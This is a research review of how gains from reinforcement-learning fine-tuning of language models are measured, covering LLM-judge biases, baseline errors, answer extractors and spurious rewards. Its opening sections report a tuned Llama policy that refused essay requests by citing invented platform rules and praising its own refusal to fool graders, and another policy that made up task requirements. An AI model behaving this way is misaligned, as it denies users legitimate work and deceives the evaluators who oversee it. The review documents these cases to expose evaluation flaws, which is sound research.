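When the researchers read the responses, they found reward hacking that the reasoning judges had seemed to prevent. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It made up the text of those rules and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold model treated the rules as real and gave the response a 9. The Llama policy used this strategy consistently in the about 100 responses the researchers inspected.

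The grading prompt already instructed the gold model to give a very poor score to any response designed to manipulate it. Adding warnings about this pattern did not help. One plausible explanation is that a judge trained on the gold model's reasoning learns its blind spots along with its standards, so responses that the policy learns in training to fool the judge can also fool the gold model.

The trick also worked on a grader from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a fixed opponent. On its 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy reached the 89.6% mentioned earlier, slightly ahead of the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. Because the grader, prompts and format all differed from those in training, this result would normally count as strong independent evidence.

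The high score still doesn't establish a gain, because the opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash and the published results give no score for the untuned Llama-3.1-8B. More importantly, the score came from manipulating the grader. Someone who asked for an essay would presumably prefer the untuned model's attempt to a refusal, so tuning may well have made the model worse. On the benchmark's 500 technical prompts, against a different opponent, the same policy scored only 39.1%. The policies based on the two Qwen models did not match its results.

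### Win rates against the untuned model

The missing comparison is a win rate against the untuned model, the share of prompts on which a grader prefers the tuned model's response. Ties usually count half:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{prompts}}$$

With an unbiased grader, 50% means that neither model is preferred overall. How ties are counted can change the result considerably. If the tuned model wins on 30 of 100 prompts, loses on 20 and ties on 50, its win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win, 60% when ties are left out, and 30% when only outright wins count. In the medical run with the strong judge, the preference for the untuned model rises from 78.4% to 82% (355 of 432 prompts) when ties are left out.

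Many graders also favour whichever response they see first. Suppose a grader picks the first response on 30% of prompts regardless of quality, and the two models are equally good. The tuned model wins 65% if its response always comes first and 35% if it always comes second. Grading every pair in both orders and averaging gives the correct 50%. However, besides requiring extra grading, this pulls the win rate towards 50% when one model really is better, because verdicts that depend only on position become ties.

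Length is harder to deal with because swapping the order leaves it unchanged. A common correction estimates how the chance of winning varies with length, and then calculates what it would be at equal length. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{W}{1-W} = \theta + \gamma\,\log_2\frac{\text{length of tuned response}}{\text{length of untuned response}}$$

where W is the chance that the tuned response wins, θ describes the preference at equal length and γ is the effect of each doubling. Suppose the tuned model wins 70% of comparisons with responses twice as long, and the differences between prompts put γ at 0.6. The logarithm of the odds at 70% is 0.85. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.25, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. If the tuned responses had been three times as long, the corrected win rate would be 47%, and the apparent gain would have vanished.

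The formula is reliable only if the data include pairs of similar length. If the tuned model always writes much more, the equal-length result is an extrapolation. The correction can also remove part of a real gain, because some responses are longer because they contain more useful advice. Reporting the win rate both with and without the correction is therefore useful.

Arena-Hard applies a correction of this kind for length and formatting, called style control. Liu and colleagues report scores with and without it. On creative writing, four of the models scored as follows:

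| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-32B | 35.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama policy that refuses | 85.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama policy from a pairwise judge | 99.2% | 90.8% |

Style control changed the scores of the two ordinary models by 24 to 31 points, but it raised the score of the policy that refuses. The last policy in the table learned from a judge that compared pairs of responses. This policy wrote extra requirements into its responses and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. Style control adjusts for length and formatting, so it can't remove the effect of false statements about the task.

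A more direct check on style is to have another model rephrase both responses in the same plain language before grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of the reward gained by training on a process reward model disappeared once the responses were rephrased. The check is valid only if the rewriting model preserves the content, and it may correct mistakes or add new ones.

A grader may also prefer text in the style of its own model family. Some of this preference cancels out when a tuned model is compared with its untuned version, since both belong to the same family. But training on a judge's rewards can pull the tuned model towards the style of the judge's family, and a grader from that family may then score it higher for that style alone. Both of the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used came from OpenAI, as did one of their graders. That grader preferred the untuned model on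 73% of prompts, about as often as Google's grader (72%) and more often than Anthropic's (68%), so there is no sign that it favoured the tuned model.

### Why more graders add little

A panel of graders protects against the quirks of any one of them only to the extent that they make different mistakes. The formula that reduced Xin's groups of eight answers to fewer than two independent ones also applies to graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the gold label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

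The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. Kohli estimates that independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

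Choosing graders from different companies did not make them independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and a panel of the best model from each family was equivalent to only 1.9 independent graders. Having the models reason before they answered raised the correlation to 0.46. The correlation may differ for open-ended writing, since these were classification tasks, but a test on pairs of responses gave a similar figure of 2.0 independent graders. In that test, all nine models still somewhat favoured the response labelled A, despite a warning in their instructions.

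Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were more strongly correlated among more capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on a set of preference pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models that make different errors can provide more independent information, but a mixed panel of eleven models was slightly less accurate than these three alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

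Ignoring the correlation can also make a chance difference look significant. If ten graders each compare the same 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. In one such example, a test that treated the votes as independent gave a p-value of about 0.04, while one that treated each pair as a single observation gave about 0.13. On one part of the benchmark, 28% of the samples that Hossain and colleagues drew showed a significant difference only under the first test.

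All these correlations were measured on responses that had not been optimized against the graders. Training could make the problem worse, because a trick that a policy learns for fooling its judge may also fool every model with the same weakness. The invented platform policy fooled a small Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a panel of all three would have been unanimous about many of those responses.

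### Stronger evidence and its weaknesses

The most direct alternative is to have experts in the subject compare the two models' responses to each prompt, shown in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The developer chooses the prompts and decides how to count ties in advance. People who wanted an essay would be unlikely to rate an unfounded refusal above a reasonable attempt. Experts are expensive, though, and a small study is imprecise. If the tuned model wins 57% of 200 comparisons without ties, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 64%. A developer with a few hundred expert comparisons can instead use them as gold labels to correct an automated grader's win rate by prediction-powered inference.

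Even in a blind comparison, experts may soon work out which model is which if one model's responses are nearly three times as long as the other's. Experts also disagree with each other and share some errors. Kohli estimated that ten people's opinions were worth between four and six independent ones, a better result than for the language models.

Persuasion is the more serious problem. An expert with five minutes per response will judge partly by fluency, confidence and apparent thoroughness, and training can improve all of these without improving the advice. The risk is greatest if the judge was also trained on human preferences, because the policy is then rewarded for whatever tends to convince people. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the experts time and reference works, and asking them to check particular claims before they state a preference. The developer can also insert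 known errors into some responses and count how many the experts miss. If they miss more errors in responses written in the tuned model's style than in the untuned model's, part of the tuned model's win rate comes from persuasion.

Graders from another model family that do not see the rubric are much cheaper than experts and can reveal what the rubric omits. They work best on prompts unlike those used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly follows this approach, although both of its graders use the rubric. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger grader from another family score the same responses to unfamiliar prompts, and the researchers track the share of criteria that only the training judge credits. They caution that the stronger grader is not ground truth.

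How closely such graders agree with experts is uncertain. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge did as well as the panel. The responses came from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel agrees with experts on responses from a policy that has trained against a judge.

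Measuring later real-world outcomes avoids relying on anyone's taste. A developer can randomly assign users to the tuned or the untuned model and then check whether the code still works after a month, the grant application succeeds or the patient's symptoms improve. But these outcomes take time, and because they depend on much besides the response, detecting small effects requires many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 12%, a developer would need about 3,800 users per model. Outcomes that are quick to measure, such as whether the user comes back, are often poor substitutes, because people may return to a model that flatters them. For medical advice, it may also be unethical to give users a model that could be worse.

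A developer can create an answer key for a small part of the evaluation by mixing in prompts that look open-ended but contain something checkable, such as a report to summarize in which two figures contradict each other, or a health question that rests on a false assumption. Each model's score is the share of these planted tasks it handles correctly. Counting refusals on a few ordinary requests with no reason to refuse would have been enough to expose the Llama policy. Impossible tasks can serve the same purpose, and *RubricArmor* mentions recent benchmarks that use them, together with deliberately misleading answers, to test rubrics.

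Planting errors in responses tests the grader. If a grader detects 12 of 40 planted errors, its estimated detection rate for errors of that kind is 30%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 45%. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the judge to observe when a policy begins to exploit them. A developer could use such a judge to check whether the planned evaluation would detect the hacking.

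Planted tasks detect only the problems the developer thought of. They may also be easier than natural ones, since an inserted error tends to stand out more than one a model makes while writing fluently. A model that handles false assumptions well doesn't necessarily write better essays, so success on planted tasks can support a win rate but can't replace it.

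## What must be the same for the tuned and the untuned model?

Cai and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.2% for the untuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the AMC 2023 competition problems. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 44.0% for the same model on the same problems. The weights were identical, so the ten-point difference comes from the prompt, the sampling settings, the scoring program or chance. A tuned model that scored 44% would have gained ten points over the first baseline and nothing over the second. A bad prompt for the untuned model can also inflate the tuned model's win rate against it.

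### How an untuned model gets too low a score

A chat template wraps a question in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Instruction-tuned models have learned to answer after those markers, and they lost accuracy without them in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. A model that has only been pretrained may never have seen the markers, and some pretrained Qwen models may do better with no template at all. Using one template for both models can therefore lower the accuracy of one of them.

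A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a bare question with another question. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt to show that a solution and a final answer should follow. Without these examples, the model may lose points on problems it can solve.

Sampling settings matter too. An answer that hits the token limit before its last line counts as wrong, and the limits in the papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Temperature can matter even more. Lowering it more than doubled the untuned Qwen model's score in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The program that extracts the answer may also fail to recognise the untuned model's format.

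Reinforcement learning tends to remove all these handicaps, because only complete answers in a readable format earn a reward under the training prompt. The score then rises even if the model solves no problem it couldn't solve before.

A wrong setting can go unnoticed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an evaluation where a default setting of the chat template switched off the model's written reasoning. Four GPUs ran for four hours, generating answers without reasoning and saving them in files labelled as containing it, and no error message appeared. The researchers noticed only because they remeasured the baseline that day and got 1.1% for a quantity that had earlier been 24%.

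### Seven papers and their baselines

In their May 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the untuned models' scores in seven widely shared papers with scores published by the models' makers or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower untuned scores than these sources did. In several, even the tuned model scored below the properly measured untuned model.

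Two papers show the size of the problem. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct rewards and on several deliberately useless ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The table gives MATH-500 scores. For the 7B model, the reported untuned score comes from Graphcore Research's post on *Spurious Rewards*, and the tuned scores are that score plus the gains that Chandak and colleagues quote.

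| Reward | Untuned, reported | Untuned, standardised | Tuned, reported | Reported gain | Gain over standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct answers | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.2% | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| 7B, wrong answers | 49.4% | 64.3% | 74.0% | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| 7B, random | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, any answer in a box | 49.4% | 64.3% | 65.8% | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5B, one training problem | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

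None of these tuned models falls below the standardised score, though one comes close. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) quotes a gain of 13.8 points for the box reward instead of 16.4. If the reported untuned score is still 49.4%, that model ends about a point below the untuned model's standardised score. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a second-hand summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, describes two clearer cases. A model trained to be more confident scored lower on school mathematics than its untuned version did with a standard answer format, and a model trained on its own certainty did not beat the official few-shot score of its starting model. The summary gives no scores for either case.

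The last column of the table mixes two set-ups. The tuned scores come from the papers' own evaluations, and the standardised set-up might raise them too. If it raised them by the same 15 points, the reported gains would be correct. The comparison therefore casts doubt on the gains but doesn't show their true size. Measuring that requires running both models in one set-up, which is why Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their tuned models and every graded answer.

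The researchers they criticised have since addressed parts of the problem. The Spurious Rewards team's post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that the findings held across several prompts. But it also supports the critics, because meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untuned 7B model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. The placeholder also beat the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues used, so even their standardised score is below what the untuned model can achieve.

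Wang and colleagues revised their abstract. It still reports the rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, but adds that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained go beyond correcting the format. On the average of six benchmarks, 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained do.

A low untuned score also makes judges look more alike than they are. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, partly flipped rewards recovered 95% of the clean gain and rewards for reasoning phrases recovered 92%, but the untuned MATH-500 score was only 4.82%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and with that baseline the shares fall to 66% and 50%. These figures also mix set-ups, but a lower baseline necessarily brings the shares closer together, because it adds the same points to every judge's gain, here about sixty that any reward would have produced.

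### Seeds, settings and hardware

Even a well-prompted model gets different scores from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because sampling answers to 30 independent problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. In their main results, most of the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points. These are still large, equivalent to about one or two problems at 3.3 points each. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

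They then varied one setting at a time. Changing the temperature moved a model's average score by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved it by up to 8. One model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between five computer clusters. Different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently, which can change a close choice between two tokens and everything that follows. But rounding should act like a new random seed, so it's surprising that such large differences remained after averaging.

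Two evaluation programs gave one model the same score but gave another model 22.2% and 17.7%. With three runs on 30 problems, this difference could be due to chance.

Hochlehnert and colleagues next tested published models in the same set-up, choosing temperature and top-p separately for each model. The AIME scores below are averaged over ten runs and the MATH-500 scores over three.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
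|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (untuned)** | 84.9% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 85.1% | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (untuned)** | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B (untuned)** | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-1.5B | 12.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
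| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models on several benchmarks almost disappeared in this test. Of the models trained from the distilled 1.5B checkpoint, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains for pretrained Qwen models, including about 15 points on MATH-500 for Oat-Zero-7B. Much of the earlier confusion was therefore about how large the gains were, rather than whether there were any. The gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to older benchmarks.

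They also point out that many reported improvements lie within the spread of the distilled model's own runs. Comparing an improvement with that spread shows how misleading a single run can be, but it is too strict a test for averages. Single runs of DeepScaleR and the distilled model overlap on AIME 2024, yet DeepScaleR's average is 8.3 points higher, with a standard error of about 2.6 points from sampling. This standard error leaves out the uncertainty from using only 30 problems, and the paired intervals described earlier are needed to account for that.

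### The same answer in a different place

Lyu studied how much models trained on mathematics really improve on other subjects. To isolate one source of false gains, Lyu left the models' outputs unchanged and varied only the program that reads them.

The main study used seven pairs of published models, each made up of a pretrained model and a version trained directly from it by reinforcement learning. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, once with an instruction to put the final answer in a box (a LaTeX command that draws a frame around it) and once without. Decoding was greedy, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Lyu then scored the stored responses with extractors copied from six public code repositories, and again with a fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in ordinary text. A response in which the fixed extractor finds no answer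 counts as wrong, whichever model wrote it.

The reported gain is the difference between the two models according to a public extractor. The part that comes from format is

$$\text{format gain} = \text{reported gain} - \text{gain under the fixed extractor}$$

and dividing it by the reported gain gives the format share. In one example from ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the tuned model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gave credit to the tuned model alone.

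Four of the pairs, all with 7B models, had clear gains on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics whose answers the fixed extractor could read. Over 46 comparisons, each combining a pair, a benchmark, a prompt and an extractor, the average gain was 22.5 points as reported and 4.0 points under the fixed extractor. The format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. Among outputs with a readable answer to such questions, 27% of the untuned models' outputs and 58% of the tuned models' outputs contained a box. On free-form mathematics, where both kinds of model almost always used boxes, the extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain.

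The fixed extractor might favour one side, so Lyu had language models read 2,720 of the responses with the source model and the right answer hidden. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%. The comparison with the fixed extractor was inconclusive by a rule Lyu set in advance, and no person has checked the readings. The share also depends on which comparisons are included. All 46 had a clearly positive reported gain, and a large format gain makes a comparison more likely to qualify. Including every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

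The result also depends on the extractor. The share was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxes, but 56% for one that also looks for letters in the text. The choice of extractor can even change the sign of the gain. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B on the 500 ARC-Challenge questions and a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions, half from ARC-Challenge and half from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Both tuned models come from the SimpleRL-Zoo release.

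| What the extractor reads | Qwen gain, in points | Llama gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the box | +30.6 | 0.0 |
| The box, or else the whole response | +30.6 | +5.0 |
| The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 | −16.0 |
| A line starting with "Answer:" | −1.8 | −19.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 | −19.0 |

Neither Llama model wrote a readable box, so the extractor that reads only boxes gave both zero. The extractor in the second row returns the whole response if it finds no box, and the scoring program then compares the response's first character with the answer key. A response that begins with "Answer" therefore counts as option A, and such accidents produced the 5-point gain.

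The loss of 19 points is no more trustworthy. After training, the Llama model stated its answers in places that the fixed extractor doesn't read. The extractor found an answer in 80 of the untuned model's 100 outputs and in 53 of the tuned model's. Of the answers it found, 73.8% were right for the untuned model and 75.5% for the tuned model. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model kept its ability, because the two percentages cover different sets of questions.

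Even on the Qwen pair, the fixed extractor overstated the gain because it missed many answers in which the untuned model wrote out an option on its own line. On a sample of 80 of these questions, both models were 90% accurate when scored by the language-model readers.

The 82% does not hold for all models. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe, the share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The 82% also doesn't describe any published gain, since Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' makers don't use them for. The same problem could still affect published results. Of 17 results on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics in recent releases, at least 13 came from programs that extracted the answer from generated text.

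### Is a format gain a real gain?

A model that reliably writes its answer in the required place is more useful than one that doesn't. If another program has to read the answer, a correct answer in the wrong place is as useless as a wrong one. This is a reason to report the format gain separately instead of discarding it.

An answer earns credit from a strict extractor only if the model states an answer, the answer is right and it is in the required place. Strict accuracy is therefore the product

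$$\text{share stated}\times\text{share right among stated}\times\text{share in the right place among right}$$

Lyu's pilot on MMLU with Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows how to use this. The gain was 18.0 points with an extractor that reads only boxes and 12.4 points with the fixed extractor. The 5.6-point difference came from writing answers in the box. The fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of the untuned model's outputs and 75.8% of the tuned model's, and those answers were right 55.8% and 56.7% of the time, respectively. So about 11.8 of the 12.4 points came from stating an answer at all, and about 0.6 from stating the right one more often. The developer can truthfully report a gain of 18 points in usable answers, but has little evidence that the model knows more.

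The value of a format gain also depends on how easily it can be achieved without training. The untuned Qwen2.5-32B boxed its answer in 1.1% of outputs without an instruction to do so and in 99.2% with a one-sentence instruction, so training could add little. The untuned models in the four 7B pairs used the box only 42% of the time even when instructed to, so training could improve their format more. Few-shot examples might also close that gap, but they would lengthen the prompt for every question.

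### Are pretrained models trying to answer?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, raise a deeper objection to using a pretrained model as the baseline for measuring gains. Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, whether or not it is correct. Textbooks contain deliberate mistakes, followed by explanations of why they are wrong. A pretrained model may therefore answer a question wrongly and then explain the error, which would be a good imitation of a textbook. Curating better training data doesn't solve this, because even good textbooks contain such passages.

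Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers can't treat a pretrained model's outputs as genuine attempts at a correct answer. They think instruction tuning changes this because the text after the marker for the model's turn always follows the instruction successfully. In their view, reinforcement learning on correct answers serves the same purpose, even when it starts directly from a pretrained model.

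This objection affects what a gain means more than whether it exists. If a pretrained model scores 3% and its tuned version 12%, the starting checkpoint is the right reference for measuring how the behaviour has changed. But part of the gain may come from learning to answer questions at all, which almost any instruction tuning would have taught. A few-shot baseline partly separates this from the rest of the gain, because after several correct solutions in the prompt, the most plausible continuation is another correct solution.

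An instruction-tuned version of the same model can serve as another baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that training raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.3% to 12.0% on MATH-500, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which anyone could have downloaded, scored 57.5%. They conclude that instruction tuning remains superior to reinforcement learning with one exception, but their scores are more mixed. For instance, Oat-Zero-7B reached 28.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.7% for the instruction-tuned model. An instruction-tuned baseline can show whether the tuned model is worth using, but it can't isolate the judge's contribution, because its makers trained it on different data.

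### Giving both models equal effort

Researchers disagree about whether the two models should have identical settings. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls for a shared decoding set-up, the same stated sampling budget and at least three seeds, since a silent change in temperature or in the number of attempts can pass for a better policy. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing temperature and top-p separately for each model. An invented example shows why both comparisons are useful:

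| | Training prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 45% | 62% |
| Tuned model | 75% | 73% |

The gain is 30 points when both models use the training prompt and 11 when both use the few-shot prompt, so identical settings alone don't make a comparison fair. If each model gets its better prompt, the gain is 13 points. A developer deciding whether to train needs this last figure, because the alternative to training is the untuned model with the best available prompt. The same effort must therefore go into finding good settings for each model.

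The following procedure puts this into practice:

1. Before looking at any scores, list the settings to try. Two templates (the model's own and plain text), prompts with and without a format instruction, zero or four solved examples, and three temperatures give 24 combinations.
2. Test every combination on both models with the same validation questions. With 200 questions, this takes 4,800 answers per model, whereas a training run of 500 steps with 256 answers each takes 128,000. Set the token limit high enough that very few answers reach it, and record how many do for each model.
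3. Choose the best combination for each model and keep it fixed. Run both models on new test questions with the same software and type of hardware, sampling several answers per question. Measure the untuned model again at this point instead of copying its score from a paper or an earlier run.
4. Score the stored answers with a strict extractor and a lenient one. Report how often each finds an answer for each model, and read a sample of the outputs on which they disagree.
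5. Report the gain with each model's best settings, and the gain with shared settings next to it. Show separately how much comes from stating an answer, getting it right and putting it in the required place. If the starting model was only pretrained, add the score of an instruction-tuned version.
6. Publish the prompts, templates, extractor code and all the graded answers, so that others can score them again without repeating the training.

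## Which control runs show that the judge caused the gain?

Comparing both models at their best settings shows whether training helped, but not whether the judge's verdicts caused the gain. Training also changes the format and length of the model's answers and how much they vary between samples, which can raise the score no matter which answers the judge accepts. A developer can isolate the effect of the verdicts by comparing the results with those of a control run, which repeats the training with one part replaced, such as the judge.

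### Random rewards

The simplest control replaces the judge with a coin toss. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, which is 74% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. In theory the model should learn nothing from random rewards, because their J is zero.

Part of this gain comes from the low untuned score discussed in the previous section. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score the untuned model already got with greedy decoding and no chat template.

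The effect also depended on the model and the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

### Why would random rewards help?

Shao and colleagues point to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it couldn't run the code. According to a summary of their work, this share rose above 90% whichever reward they used, and accuracy rose with it. The Llama and OLMo models either didn't write code or did worse when they wrote it.

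A random reward can strengthen an existing habit because GRPO clips large changes in a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at 50% has a band from 40% to 60%. Inside the band, random rewards raise and lower the probability equally often, so the changes cancel on average. Outside it, clipping removes the updates that would move the probability further away and keeps those that would move it back. A token that starts at 85% has a band from 68% to 102%. Its probability can't exceed 100%, so it never crosses the upper limit, and clipping can only correct it upwards. Over many updates, probable tokens become more probable, and so do habits built from them.

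Wu and colleagues accept that clipping has this effect but think it mainly brings out memorised answers. They attribute this to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's pretraining data. They gave two models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
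| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. In one case, a related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It added the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

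This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show whether memory explains the gain from random rewards. To investigate that, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, copied internal activations from a model tuned on misleading rewards into the untuned one. They traced the recovery of correct answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and found that scaling certain neurons could strengthen or weaken the effect. They found no such pattern in Llama.

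However, they classified a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. That definition would also include questions the model solved because it wrote more code or used a better format. Their choice of benchmarks also raises doubt, because MinervaMath was one of the two on which accuracy changed most, yet the Qwen model could complete almost no MinervaMath problems from memory in the test by Wu and colleagues.

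### A test that no model has seen

To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five calculation steps, and separately on 700 with ten, keeping 300 of each for validation. Because the answers often have many decimal places, a right-or-wrong reward would almost never have been positive. They instead used

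$$r = 1 - \tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. Under this reward, the model improved steadily, and its average reward eventually exceeded the best that the untuned model had achieved in 16 attempts per problem. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on the five-step problems, which disappeared on the ten-step ones. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, performance collapsed.

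Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination and not from the model's general mathematical strength. Their evidence does not rule out mathematical strength, because the new problems were also harder for the model. If random rewards only help a model on tasks it can already nearly do, they should fail on long decimal arithmetic even if MATH-500 had never leaked.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, support this alternative. They re-examined several surprising claims, including that rewards needn't be very accurate and that a single training example can be enough. They used a model's pass@k before training to measure how well it suited a task. Many of the claims held only where the model already had a high pass@k, while ordinary reinforcement learning also worked in the harder settings.

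Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also emphasise the model's strength. They agree that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied but find that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. Gupta and Joshi add that, in the same study, the clipping effect was too small to carry a learning signal and models outside the Qwen family also improved. Chen and colleagues prefer the explanation that random rewards do less harm to an accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

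*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation with two checkpoints of one OLMo model. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had been trained on another five billion tokens of more specialised data. Both were then trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so both were exposed to the same wrong answers. The problems were computer-generated, which makes leakage unlikely.

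| Who wrote the stored answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint | Best final score, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 points | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 points | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the gain depends on something about the model besides the quality of its answers. Mao and colleagues think the later checkpoint had abilities it did not yet use reliably. In another experiment, they replaced every problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

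The average gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs came almost entirely from one lucky run. That run started from the later checkpoint, at 13.5%, and reached 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. The 16 runs gained 72 points in total, so the other 15 together gained only 5.5. Anyone who uses gold labels to pick out the lucky run is also using information about correctness that the rewards did not contain.

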